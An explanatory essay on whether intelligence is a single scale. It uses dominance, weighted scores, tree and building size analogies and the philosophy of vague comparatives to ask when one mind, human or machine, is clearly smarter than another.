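# Is intelligence a single scale, and when does "smarter than" break down?

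## What does it mean to call intelligence one-dimensional?

Intelligence is a general name for the abilities that let a person, an animal or a machine solve problems, learn and act effectively. A teacher may call one pupil brighter than another, a farmer may call pigs cleverer than sheep, and since the 1960s writers on artificial intelligence have asked what would happen if a machine became smarter than any human. These comparisons treat intelligence as a single quantity, like height. Psychologists, philosophers, computer scientists and animal behaviour researchers disagree about whether it is one, because a mind can be strong in one ability and weak in another.

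### A working definition

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A squirrel that remembers where it buried its nuts has some intelligence, and so does a program that plans a delivery route. A boulder that rolls down a hill has none, since it has no goal and uses no information. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what psychologists' definitions shared and reached a similar definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". On this view, memory, planning and reasoning together produce intelligence, but other abilities could produce it too, including ones that humans lack.

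Others define intelligence in terms of learning. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity". In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher Chollet defines it as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. If two systems begin with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one becomes more skilled. Chollet separates intelligence from skill because enough built-in knowledge or training can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it barely generalises. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a later commentary in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion can be reduced to it.

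The choice of definition can change a ranking. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child may adapt quickly to new situations but makes mistakes, including mistakes in reasoning, that an adult would avoid. Judging by speed of learning may put the child higher, while judging by current ability will put the adult higher. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition is a convenient starting point because it covers both readings, allowing that success at a task may come only after practice. Switching to the learning definition would not settle whether intelligence has one dimension, since a person can learn languages quickly and still struggle badly with maps, and Chollet himself ties any measure of intelligence to a particular scope of tasks.

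### Three claims in one phrase

Calling intelligence one-dimensional can mean any of three claims. The single-component claim is that memory, reasoning, spatial skill and other abilities are all expressions of one underlying thing. The ranking claim is that for any two minds, either one is more intelligent or they are equally intelligent. The measurement claim is that intelligence comes in amounts, so it makes sense to ask how much smarter one mind is than another.

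People often conflate these three claims. Chilson and Schwitzgebel criticize a "linear model", which is the ranking claim that all intelligent beings fall, at least roughly, on a line from less to more intelligent. But much of their case against it concerns components, since they doubt that general intelligence is a unified capacity. They also warn against judging which kind of entity is smarter "and by how much", which concerns amounts. The three claims need separate treatment because an argument can refute one without refuting another.

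In the decathlon, athletes compete in ten events, a table converts each time, height and distance into points, and the highest total wins. Sprinting and throwing the discus are different abilities, so the single-component claim is false of athletics, but the decathlon still ranks any two athletes who finish it. The ranking depends on the table, which officials chose, and a table that gave more points for throws would reorder some of the field. It would be a further step, and an odd one, to say that a decathlete with 8,000 points is twice the athlete of one with 4,000.

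Something with many components can still be measured. A basket of bread, soap and coffee has an exact cost, because prices fix how much soap is worth a loaf of bread. A large part of the dispute over intelligence is whether anything fixes how much memory is worth a given amount of spatial skill. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think nothing does, because there are many possible goals and environments, and no definitive way to sort them into types and weigh the types against each other. Legg and Hutter saw the same difficulty and tried to overcome it by giving each environment a weight that depends on its complexity.

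We can also sometimes rank things without being able to measure the differences between them. A geologist can order minerals by hardness by seeing which ones scratch which, but scratch tests alone don't show how much harder one mineral is than another. Even when a complete ranking isn't possible, some pairs can still be ranked. For someone choosing a flat by rent, space and commute, a flat that is cheaper, larger and closer to work than another is clearly better. But a cheap flat far from work and an expensive one nearby may have no settled order, even if the person knows every relevant fact about both.

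### Profiles, orders and dominance

A mind's ability profile is a list of its levels on separate abilities. Psychologists already use such profiles. David Wechsler, whose intelligence tests became standard in the later twentieth century, thought that a test should report a person's performance in each area as well as an overall score. Here are three invented profiles, with each ability marked out of ten.

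| | Memory | Reasoning | Spatial skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Ben | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Cleo | 9 | 5 | 6 |

Ana matches Ben on reasoning and beats him on memory and spatial skill, so her profile dominates his. In general, a profile (a₁, …, aₙ) dominates a profile (b₁, …, bₙ) if aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every ability i, and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one. Neither Ana's profile nor Cleo's dominates the other, since Ana reasons better and Cleo remembers better. The same is true of Ben and Cleo.

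Dominance therefore gives a partial order, a ranking that orders some pairs but not others. Here it orders one of the three pairs. A total order ranks every pair, either placing one thing above the other or placing them level. (Strictly, mathematicians reserve the term for rankings without ties, but the distinction doesn't matter here.) In both kinds of order, if Ana is above Ben and Ben is above Dev, Ana must be above Dev.

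In some real pairs of machines, neither dominates the other, because each can do something the other cannot. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a self-driving car with a chessboard in full view of its camera could not make a legal move, and that the best chess program could not find its way to city hall.

An aggregation rule, which turns each profile into one overall score, will convert the partial order into a total one. The simplest rule adds the marks:

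- With equal weights Ana has 21, Cleo 20 and Ben 17.
- If memory counts three times, Cleo leads with 38, Ana has 35 and Ben 27.
- If reasoning counts three times, Ana has 37, Ben 33 and Cleo 30.

Cleo ranks second, then first, then last. Ana ranks ahead of Ben every time, and would under any set of positive weights, because her profile dominates his.

Any rule that gives each mind a number, such as its date of birth, produces a total order of minds. The ranking claim is interesting only if it means that one of these orders is the right order of intelligence, or nearly right.

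### What the numbers on a scale mean

What we can infer from numbers assigned by a rule depends on the type of scale they form. Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale, which shows only order. The gap between first and second may be a hundredth of a second, and the gap between second and third a full minute. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which equal differences stand for equal amounts, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. Kilograms form a ratio scale, on which zero means no mass, so a 20-kilogram sack is twice as heavy as a 10-kilogram one, and the ratio is the same in pounds.

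The ranking claim requires only an ordinal scale. The measurement claim requires an interval scale for differences to be meaningful, and a ratio scale for one mind to be called twice as intelligent as another. You can't tell which kind of scale a number belongs to from the number alone. A 2 could mean second place in a race, which is ordinal, or two kilograms, which is on a ratio scale.

### Where the dispute arose

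Intelligence tests gave people a single number. Alfred Binet's 1905 test set children thirty short tasks, such as counting coins, comparing weights and remembering digits, and compared each child's result with those of others the same age. William Stern later introduced the intelligence quotient, or IQ, which divided the age level at which a child performed by the child's real age and multiplied the result by 100. A ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern tests have dropped the quotient and fit scores to a bell curve centered on 100, so an IQ always expresses a person's standing relative to some group, as Legg and Hutter stress. Any two people with scores can be ranked, even if their strengths differ, and Charles Spearman's work on the correlations between different tests encouraged the belief that this ranking reflects one general ability. People had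 long ranked whole species in the same way, on a ladder of animals with humans at the top.

The argument took its present form in writing about superintelligence. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and reasoned that it would design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised a version of the idea in 2005, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it at book length in 2014. In the original 2020 text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, Vincent Müller wrote that Kurzweil and Bostrom both appear to assume that intelligence has a single dimension and that intelligent agents are "totally-ordered in the mathematical sense", though neither examines intelligence at length in his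 book. The writer Kevin Kelly and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had raised related objections in the previous decade. Müller's sentence is not in the rewritten article of 2026, but it is still the clearest short statement of what critics object to.

The charge of treating intelligence as one-dimensional fits some of what Kurzweil and Bostrom wrote better than the rest. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This is close to dominance, or superiority in every domain, and it doesn't require that all intellects can be ranked. One can say that Ana is above Ben without having any view about Cleo. Bostrom makes another lopsided comparison when he puts the AI of 2014 far below humans "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". But he also describes a machine that climbs to approximate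 parity with a human being, then to parity with humanity as a whole, and then beyond. A system whose strengths differ from ours might go from clearly below us to clearly above us without ever being at parity, through a long stretch in which neither description fits. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the objection by contrasting intelligence with a mountain. Anyone who reaches a mountain's summit must have passed the three-quarter mark, whatever the path, but they hold that intelligence has no well-defined summit and no such mark.

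Kurzweil's argument relies on computing power, which has a ratio scale, since one processor can perform twice as many operations per second as another. Müller saw obvious weaknesses in equating computing power with intelligence, and unless the two are equated, the ratio scale for one does not apply to the other. Claims of exponential growth in intelligence are even more vulnerable, because they presuppose the measurement claim. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that a rising curve needs a linear order on its vertical axis, but an exponential curve needs more than order. If the scores 2, 4, 8 and 16 carry only order, we can relabel them 1, 2, 3 and 4, which turns the exponential curve into a straight line.

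Few people on either side would now deny that intelligence, on the working definition, draws on many abilities, but this doesn't rule out comparing minds. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Yet dominance alone would allow very few comparisons between different kinds of mind, because one mind doesn't dominate another if the other is better at even one thing. Bats interpret sonar better than people do, as Bostrom notes, and a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic. So no human dominates a bat or a calculator, though hardly anyone would hesitate to call the human more intelligent. If intelligence has many components, which comparisons are still valid?

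## How can "larger than" and "smarter than" be clear at the extremes and unsettled in the middle?

A person is better than a pocket calculator at nearly everything except arithmetic, but because of that one exception, the person does not dominate the calculator. Comparisons of physical size have the same problem. Objects differ in height, girth, volume and weight, and one object can exceed another on some of these and fall short on others. People still often call one thing larger than another, and usually everyone agrees. How they do this suggests how comparisons between minds could work.

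### The largest tree in the world

The tallest living tree is Hyperion, a coast redwood in northern California. Guinness World Records' *Tallest tree living* gives its height as 116.07 metres in 2019 and its dry mass above ground as about 209 tonnes. General Sherman, a giant sequoia, is only 83.6 metres tall but has a dry mass of about 582 tonnes, according to Guinness World Records' *Largest living tree (volume)*. Its trunk has a volume of 1,389 cubic metres, compared with roughly 530 for Hyperion's. Which tree is larger therefore depends on whether you compare them by height or by volume and mass.

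Other trees are larger by other measures. A Montezuma cypress near Oaxaca in Mexico measures 36 metres around the trunk, more than Sherman. In Utah, some 47,000 aspen stems grow from a single root system. If we count the whole grove as one plant, it may weigh 6,000 tonnes, ten times as much as Sherman.

Agreeing to compare trees by volume doesn't settle every ranking either. The National Park Service's *The Largest Trees in the World* ranks giant sequoias by trunk volume alone, which puts General Grant second to Sherman. Scientists who measured another sequoia, the President, in 2011 and 2012 found that it would rank second, ahead of Grant, if branches were counted too.

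A bonsai pine half a metre tall is smaller than any of these trees by height, girth, volume and weight, so we can rank it without choosing between height and volume or deciding whether branches count. Hyperion and Sherman are hard to rank because each is much larger than the other by some measure.

### Why a building is larger than a person

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, April 1, 2017) parodies arguments against superintelligence by turning them into seven joke proofs that no machine will ever be larger than a human. In one, humans already have "universal largeness", because anyone who wants to be taller can stand on a chair. In another, no machine could be larger than a human and that machine together.

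According to the second of the seven proofs, "human-level largeness" could refer to height, volume, weight, or something more complicated, such as the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. There are infinitely many such metrics, and people who talk about supersized machines have no particular one in mind. The conclusion is that predictions of supersized machines are meaningless, and that any future machine will be larger than humans on some metrics and smaller on others. According to a footnote, some systems, such as lamp posts, already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

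A comparison can be meaningful before anyone picks a metric, and a speaker needs to pick one only if the metrics disagree. "This office block is larger than that person" is obviously true, even though size has as many metrics as intelligence and the speaker may not know which one they mean. If the lack of a chosen metric made "smarter than" meaningless for machines, it would make this sentence meaningless too.

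The meaning of "large" rules out some metrics, even though it doesn't tell us whether to go by height or by volume. This matters because, among infinitely many metrics, a few are bound to rank a person above an office block. Surface area per litre of volume is one of them, but nobody who understands the word "large" would use it to measure size, since it falls when an object grows without changing shape. The joke formula has a similar defect. If we measure in metres, a person with a 0.9-metre waist gets a negative size, because the logarithm of 0.9 is negative, and growing taller would make that person smaller still.

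The writer Kevin Kelly has argued that because intelligence is not a single dimension, "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. The computer scientist Edward Felten replied in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Felten leaves open whether machine intelligence must have many dimensions, but he denies that this would make "smarter than humans" meaningless. His counterexample is playing center field in baseball, which requires running, throwing, telling balls from strikes, and hitting both accurately and with power. Every major league center fielder is far better than Felten at each of these skills, so every one of them is a better center fielder than he is.

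One counterexample is enough to refute Kelly's inference, so having many dimensions doesn't by itself make comparison meaningless for center fielders, buildings or minds. But the baseball and tree examples can't show that any given pair of minds is a clear case. Two professional players may have no settled order if one is faster and the other hits with more power. To find out whether a human and a machine are more like two professionals or like a professional and Felten, we need evidence about what each can do.

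Felten also describes one mind as more intelligent than another when it is superior in every dimension. That condition is too strict to rank the person above the calculator, which is better at arithmetic. A better rule would allow a few exceptions without requiring one exact measure of intelligence.

### Agreement across weightings

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes a rule of this kind for judging music in *Ambijectivity* (Slate Star Codex, 2013). He observes that whether Mozart's music is better than Beethoven's seems to be a matter of opinion, while whether it is better than a three-year-old's banging on a toy piano does not. He suggests breaking "better" into perhaps a thousand specific questions, such as whose music more people prefer or whose follows the rules of music theory more precisely. People weigh these questions differently, and those weights decide whether Mozart or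 Beethoven comes out ahead. The child might win on two of the questions, but no one defines "better" in a way that gives those two more weight than the other 998.

One of Alexander's readers objected that good music is simply music that moves the listener, and that a child could move some people more than Mozart could. If only the listener's enjoyment counts, the reader is right. Alexander's verdict depends on limits to what people can reasonably mean by "better", and a comparison can't be clearer than those limits.

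The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen worked out the logic of such comparisons for human welfare. *The Standard of Living* (Sen, 1985) starts from the "dominance partial ordering", which ranks one way of living above another if it has more of at least one of the things that make up a standard of living and no less of the rest. When each way of living has more of something than the other, we have to ask how much the different things matter. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) adds that comparisons between people may be only partial, "often based on the intersection of different points of view", which contains just the rankings on which all those points of view agree. He says these partial comparisons can still make a major difference to social judgements.

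The same idea gives a rule for minds. Suppose each ability i gets a positive weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. A mind with the profile (a₁, …, aₙ) then has the score w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ. Some weightings are admissible, meaning that the meaning of "intelligent" does not rule them out. The rule is:

**A is smarter than B if A has the higher score on every admissible weighting.**

If A wins on some admissible weightings and B on others, the rule doesn't rank them, whether we call them equal, incomparable or borderline. The rule produces a partial order, because if A beats B on every admissible weighting and B beats C on every one, then A also beats C on every one. The same approach works with other ways of combining abilities, but weighted sums are easiest to follow.

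How many pairs the rule can order depends on how many weightings are admissible. If every set of positive weights is admissible, A ranks above B only if A dominates B, because nearly all the weight could go to an ability on which B is ahead. If only one set is admissible, the rule gives an answer for every pair, as in the decathlon. Some comparisons don't need exact weights, so they can be settled even if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that nothing fixes those weights.

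### Working through some profiles

Two new profiles, C = (9, 3, 5) and D = (4, 8, 6), give scores for memory, reasoning and spatial skill in that order. With equal weights, D leads 6 to about 5.7. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, C leads 6.5 to 5.5. If reasoning and spatial skill always share the remaining weight equally, C leads whenever memory gets more than 0.375. It is hard to see how a memory weight of 0.33 could fit the meaning of "intelligent" while 0.4 does not, so the comparison is unsettled.

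Neither of the profiles (9, 8, 0.9) and (2, 3, 1) dominates the other, since the second is slightly ahead on spatial skill. But the second wins only if spatial skill gets more than 98 per cent of the total weight, however memory and reasoning share the rest. Someone who weighed abilities like this would really be talking about spatial skill, so the first mind is clearly smarter even though it doesn't dominate.

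A bigger advantage in one ability makes the result depend more on the limits we set on the weights. Suppose a person scores (9, 9, 0) on memory, reasoning and sonar, and a bat scores (2, 1, 10). The bat scores higher overall once sonar gets about 43 per cent of the weight, with memory and reasoning again sharing the rest equally. Most people would find 43 per cent absurdly high for sonar, but that is a judgement about what intelligence is, and it doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

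Allowing exceptions matters because dominance becomes rare as the number of abilities grows. Suppose two minds have random profiles across ten independent abilities, with no ties. Each mind is equally likely to win on any one ability and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning on all ten, so one dominates the other in 1 pair out of 512. With three abilities the figure is 1 in 4, and with twenty it is 1 in 524,288. Dominance is more common if abilities tend to rise and fall together, but a long enough list will usually include some exception.

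A comparison can also move from clear to unsettled and back to clear if we keep C at (9, 3, 5) and raise or lower D by the same number of points on every ability. Marks can now go above ten, and reasoning and spatial skill again each get half of the weight not given to memory.

| Change to D | D's profile | C leads if memory's weight is |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | (1, 5, 3) | any positive weight |
| −1 | (3, 7, 5) | above 0.25 |
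| 0 | (4, 8, 6) | above 0.375 |
| +1 | (5, 9, 7) | above 0.5 |
| +3 | (7, 11, 9) | above 0.75 |
| +5 | (9, 13, 11) | none, since D dominates C |

The shape of D's profile never changes. C is ahead on every weighting of this kind at the top of the table, and D is ahead on all of them at the bottom. In between, the answer depends on how much memory matters, and there is no row where D definitely overtakes C. A steadily improving machine could pass us in the same way, without any moment when the two of us were equal.

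A comparison is clear when one mind's overall lead is large relative to any advantages the other has. Minds that are far apart overall often meet this condition, since only a very uneven profile can make up for a large general deficit. But being far apart is neither necessary nor sufficient for a clear comparison. A profile of (6.1, 6.1, 6.1) beats (6, 6, 6) on every weighting, though the gap is tiny. The original C and D differ by five points on both memory and reasoning, and their comparison is still unsettled.

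### Narrowing the weights

We can rank more pairs if we agree to exclude some weightings. The three earlier profiles were Ana (7, 8, 6), Ben (5, 8, 4) and Cleo (9, 5, 6). Dominance ranks only Ana and Ben, but tighter limits on the weights rank the other two pairs.

| Weight allowed for each ability | What every weighting agrees on |
|---|---|
| Any positive weight | Ana is above Ben |
| 0.25 to 0.45 | Ana and Cleo are both above Ben |
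| 0.30 to 0.40 | Ana is above Cleo, and Cleo is above Ben |

The narrowest limits rank these three completely without fixing the weights exactly. They don't determine whether C or D ranks higher, because C leads when memory gets a weight of 0.4 and the other two abilities get 0.3 each, while D leads when the weights are equal.

Economists use the same method to check rankings of countries. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines health, education and income into one number, so its rankings depend on the weight given to each. In *Rank robustness of composite indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) found that some of the index's country rankings stay the same whatever the weights, while others are quite fragile. They call a comparison robust if no weighting in a given set reverses it, which is equivalent to the rule of agreement.

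Robustness can also come in degrees. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) propose a numerical measure of it that takes an initial set of weights into account. A simple version starts with equal weights, then lets some fraction of the total weight go to any ability while the rest stays evenly spread. D's lead over C disappears once a sixteenth of the weight is free to move, so it would survive hardly any disagreement about what matters. The lead of (9, 8, 0.9) over (2, 3, 1) would survive almost any such disagreement, because it lasts until more than 97 per cent of the weight is free.

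Real comparisons can depend heavily on the choice of weights even when an index has few components. *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness* (Seth and McGillivray, 2016) examines countries whose development index rose between 1980 and 2013. More than two-thirds of these improvements did not hold under the alternative weights chosen in the paper. This is a reason to doubt that small gains on an index of intelligence mean much, though it is weaker evidence about large gaps.

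In a later version of the paper, Seth and McGillivray (2018) assume that people have agreed on a minimum and a maximum weight for each component. People could try this sensible way of choosing which weights to test for intelligence too. They might well agree that reasoning deserves more than a token weight. They would find it harder to agree on a minimum for spatial skill, and harder still for abilities that humans don't have.

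### How far minds resemble trees

The analogy with size is weakest where it depends on an agreed list of measures. Height, volume and mass are physical quantities with agreed units, and two surveyors who measure the same tree will get similar answers, but nobody has an agreed list of the abilities that make up intelligence. One of Felten's readers commented that we pretty much know the component skills of center field, and asked whether we know those of intelligence as well. The reader didn't mention that a baseball team also has a goal, winning games, which gives its manager a reason to value one skill above another. Intelligence serves too many different goals for any one of them to provide such a reason.

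Disputes about welfare have followed the same pattern. Sen separates which things have value from how valuable each one is. He notes that critics of the Pareto principle, which applies dominance to the welfare of a whole society, have objected to its list of things that matter but not to the dominance reasoning. By his test, something belongs on a list if improving it, while everything else stays the same, raises the standard of living. For intelligence, we can similarly ask whether a mind that improved at one ability, and stayed the same at everything else, would be more intelligent. Reasoning passes easily and running speed fails, but perfect pitch and a sense of humour are harder to place.

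How we divide the list of abilities can also affect the result. Suppose a psychologist splits memory into memory for words and memory for faces, and that C scores 9 on both while D scores 4 on both. D led when there were three equally weighted abilities, but with four, C leads by 6.5 to 5.5. Neither mind has changed, but splitting memory raised its share of the total weight from a third to a half, so equal weighting is not as neutral as it seems.

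Changing the units can also change which mind scores higher overall. If we mark spatial skill out of 10,000 instead of 10 and leave the other scales alone, (9, 8, 0.9) becomes (9, 8, 900), and (2, 3, 1) becomes (2, 3, 1000). The second mind now scores higher once spatial skill gets about 6 per cent of the weight, when before it needed more than 98. The rule of agreement therefore needs limits on the marking schemes as well as on the weights. Dominance isn't affected by this change of units, because it depends only on which mind is ahead on each ability.

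If we score arithmetic by sums per second, a calculator's lead over a person is so large that it could rank first even if arithmetic has a small weight. We call the person smarter because we don't believe that doing sums a thousand times faster is worth a thousand times as much intelligence. This is surely right, but it is a judgement about intelligence that we have to make in addition to choosing the abilities and their weights.

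Physical fitness may be a better analogy for intelligence than size is, because it too consists of abilities. A marathon runner has more endurance and a weightlifter has more strength, but there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other, so neither is clearly fitter. Both are clearly fitter than someone who gets out of breath on a flight of stairs. Fitness therefore has both clear and unsettled cases even though people disagree about its components, which suggests that the same could be true of intelligence without an agreed list of the abilities it includes.

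But fitness is hard to compare between different kinds of thing. A forklift can lift more than any weightlifter, but we don't ask which is fitter, because our standards of fitness are for human bodies. If our standards of intelligence were only for human minds, asking whether a program is smarter than a person might be just as odd. However, the working definition of intelligence, the capacity to use information to achieve goals, doesn't mention humans. On that definition, intelligence is more like size, which we can compare across trees, buildings and people.

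The AI researcher Julian Togelius thinks the comparison with size is misleading. In *Analogies for thinking about intelligence as a quantity* (2023), he says that the jokes in the supersized machines paper depend on treating intelligence and mass as the same sort of thing. Mass has a simple definition that doesn't refer to any particular organism or machine, and it has no upper limit. He sees no reason to believe that intelligence is like this. His criticism is fair if someone takes the paper to show that intelligence could grow forever, as a machine's mass might. But it doesn't affect the argument about measurement, which depends on largeness having many metrics rather than being simply mass.

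Two of Togelius's other comparisons raise problems for the rule of agreement. The first is speed in a direction. Someone travelling north may also be travelling west, but can't be travelling south. If getting better at one ability always made a mind worse at another, no mind could be ahead on everything, and clear cases would be harder to find. The second is colour, which we can describe by its amounts of red, green and blue. White light from a screen has more of all three than navy blue, but we would call it brighter, not more coloured. Being ahead on every component is useful only if the components add up to something. For intelligence this could be the capacity to achieve goals, since better memory or reasoning generally helps with that.

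Togelius also compares intelligence with funniness. People disagree about which jokes are funny, partly for cultural reasons, but most accept that some comedians are funnier than others. If the funniest joke you have ever heard is a 10, it is hard to imagine one that scores 100. Like size, funniness has clear cases and unsettled ones, but it has no units and no obvious room for unlimited growth. If intelligence is more like funniness than like mass, "smarter than" can still be true of many pairs, but "a hundred times smarter" may be meaningless.

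## When neither of two minds is clearly smarter, are they equal, incomparable or a borderline case?

The rule of agreement leaves two minds unranked when admissible weightings order them differently, but it doesn't determine their relation. They might be equally smart, one might be smarter without anyone knowing which, or there might be no fact about how they compare. Philosophers and linguists have argued about such cases for fifty years, and one of their standard examples is the word "clever".

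### Smith and Jones

In *Two theories about adjectives* (1975), the philosopher Hans Kamp imagined two people, Smith and Jones. Jones is more quick-witted, but Smith is much better at solving mathematical problems. Kamp thought it "perhaps not clear" whether Smith is cleverer, because we take both abilities as signs of cleverness "without a canon for weighing these criteria against each other". In his view, we can't truly call either person cleverer until someone decides how to weigh the two abilities. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl quote this passage in *The case for comparability* (2022) to argue against it. They mention that the linguist Sally McConnell-Ginet had made a similar point about the word "intelligent" in 1973.

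The linguist Klein (1980), in *A Semantics for Positive and Comparative Adjectives*, explained how "clever" differs from "tall". "Tall" is vague, since there is no obvious height at which a person becomes tall, but "taller than" is not, because measuring any two people shows who is taller. Both "clever" and "cleverer than" are vague. In Klein's example, Sue is better with numbers and Dick is better with people. "Sue is cleverer than Dick" is true in a conversation where only numbers matter, and false in one where only handling people matters. If both matter and the speakers have no accepted way to weigh them, Klein thinks the sentence is neither true nor false, since the speakers could still settle on either answer.

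Klein also explains why "neither is cleverer" doesn't mean "they are exactly as clever as each other". Suppose only mathematical skill counts, and neither Jude nor Mona is ahead. Jude may still be ahead if we count only mental arithmetic, and Mona if we count only proof theory. They would be exactly as clever as each other only if they stayed level however we refined the standard. Smith and Jones are not, because favouring either mathematics or quick wits puts one of them ahead.

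### The small-improvement argument

Another argument against equality keeps the standard fixed. Dorr and colleagues credit its first version to Ronald de Sousa in 1974 and its most influential one to Joseph Raz in 1985. In a version by the philosopher Ruth Chang, a career as a clarinettist seems neither better nor worse than a career as a lawyer. Paying the clarinettist ten dollars more makes the music career slightly better, but it still doesn't seem better than the legal one. So the two careers were not equally good to begin with.

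For Smith and Jones, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that Smith and Jones are equally smart.
2. Smith takes a short course and becomes slightly better at mathematics, while all her other abilities stay the same. She is now slightly smarter than she was.
3. Anyone who is smarter than one of two equals is also smarter than the other. So Smith is now smarter than Jones.
4. But Smith and Jones seem as hard to rank as before, because a little more mathematics doesn't tell us how much mathematics counts against quick wits.
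5. So Smith and Jones were not equally smart.

Height behaves differently. If two children are exactly the same height and one grows a millimetre, that child is now taller.

Dorr and colleagues complain that this kind of argument would refute far too many ordinary claims. The chair of a hiring committee might say that two candidates have equally good CVs. It would be silly to object that one more term of teaching would have improved one CV without clearly putting it ahead. They suggest that "equally good" often has a coarse meaning, on which small differences don't count, and that the argument switches from that meaning to a finer one.

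People may well use "equally" this way. Smith and Jones are equally smart in that sense because they are in the same broad band. But we still don't know how they compare in the finer sense, in which Smith's short course did make her smarter.

### Why "neither is smarter" cannot be chained

If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. The small-improvement argument shows that "neither is clearly smarter" doesn't work this way. Suppose neither Smith nor Jones is clearly smarter. Smith then takes a course and becomes clearly smarter than before, but neither Smith nor Jones is clearly smarter than the other even now.

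The two ends of such a chain can be far apart. Suppose only quick wits and mathematics count, marks can go above ten, and admissible weightings give mathematics between 30 and 70 per cent of the weight.

| | Quick wits | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 14 |
| B (Jones) | 9 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 7 |

A beats B only if mathematics gets more than about 31 per cent of the weight, and C beats B only if it gets more than about 67 per cent. Both thresholds fall within the admissible range of weights, so neither comparison with B is settled. But A is as quick as C and twice as good at mathematics, so A is clearly smarter than C.

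An interviewer might be unable to rank A against B, or B against C, yet find that A is clearly smarter than C when comparing them directly. Grouping minds into levels by putting together every pair that nobody can rank would give all three the same grade and hide the difference between A and C.

### Is there a fact that nobody knows?

One answer, the ignorance view, is that Smith is smarter, Jones is smarter, or they are exactly equal, and we don't know which. We often know too little to compare two people, as when Smith has taken one short mathematics test and Jones has taken none. The view is also simple, since it treats "smarter than" just like "taller than".

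Suppose we knew everything about two minds, including every problem each could solve and how long it would take. We still wouldn't know how much weight to give to mathematics. To believe there is a hidden fact about which mind is smarter, we would have to think that the meaning of "smart" sets an exact weight for each ability, even though nobody can detect it. Some philosophers accept this for vague words in general. They think our use of "tall" sets an exact height at which people become tall, and that we can't find out what it is.

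This view is hard to refute because, if it is true, we should expect not to find the exact weight. It is also hard to believe, because people use "smart" loosely and in different ways, and it is unclear how their usage could give mathematics 52 per cent of the weight rather than 53. Dorr and colleagues reply that a single correct weighting is no more incredible than other consequences of vagueness, such as one cent of salary making the difference between a good career and one that isn't good. The comparison is fair, but someone who finds the exact weight incredible may find the one-cent difference incredible too.

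### Has nobody made the word precise enough?

On the indeterminacy view, the claim that Smith is smarter than Jones is neither definitely true nor definitely false, and no hidden fact settles it. The philosopher John Broome defends this view for comparisons in general. In *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, he argues that when neither of two things seems better, yet they don't seem equally good, this is just vagueness in "better than". He gives colours as another example, since two colours may not seem equally red even though neither seems redder.

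Klein and others treat such cases with a method called supervaluation. A sentence is definitely true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise, definitely false if it is false on every one, and indeterminate otherwise. If the acceptable ways of making "smarter" precise are the admissible weightings, this gives the rule of agreement.

The method also shows why the small-improvement argument is persuasive. If Jones scores 9 for quick wits and 5 for mathematics, and Smith scores 5 and 9, they are equally smart only when mathematics gets exactly half the weight. If the short course then raises Smith's mathematics mark to 9.1, she is smarter than Jones when mathematics gets half the weight, but still not when it gets 49 per cent or less.

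So "neither was smarter before the course" is true on one weighting, and "Smith is not smarter than Jones after the course" is true on others, but no weighting makes both true. We accept both because neither is definitely false, and we don't notice that they can't be true together. The argument still proves that Smith and Jones were not definitely equal, because if they had been equal on every weighting, the course would have put Smith ahead on every weighting, and it didn't.

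Under supervaluation, oddly, a statement can be definitely true even though none of its parts is. On every weighting, Smith is smarter, Jones is smarter, or they are equal. So it is definitely true that one of the three holds, but not definite which. Klein accepted this, but Kamp did not, because he thought the principle that any two things can be compared should fail for words with several independent criteria.

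Chang objects that hard comparisons don't feel like borderline cases. If a man is borderline bald, she argues, we can decide to call him bald or not bald and nothing more is at stake, whereas people who disagree about a hard comparison seem to have something real to argue about. Dorr and colleagues answer that plainly vague questions can be just as perplexing. In a long series of careers, each slightly better than the last, nobody can find where the good ones begin, yet where they begin doesn't feel arbitrary.

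Two teachers who disagree about whether Smith or Jones is smarter may really be arguing about which ability a school should encourage. That disagreement can be substantial even if the meaning of "smart" doesn't settle how much each ability counts.

### Could they be on a par?

Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, argued that valuable things are never incomparable, but that there are more ways of comparing them than people usually suppose. She later called the relation people overlook parity. Two things are on a par if they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equal.

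Parity fits the way people talk about Smith and Jones. We might say they are "in the same league", which is a kind of comparison. It would be odd to say that of a world-class mathematician and a quick-witted toddler, even though each does something better than the other.

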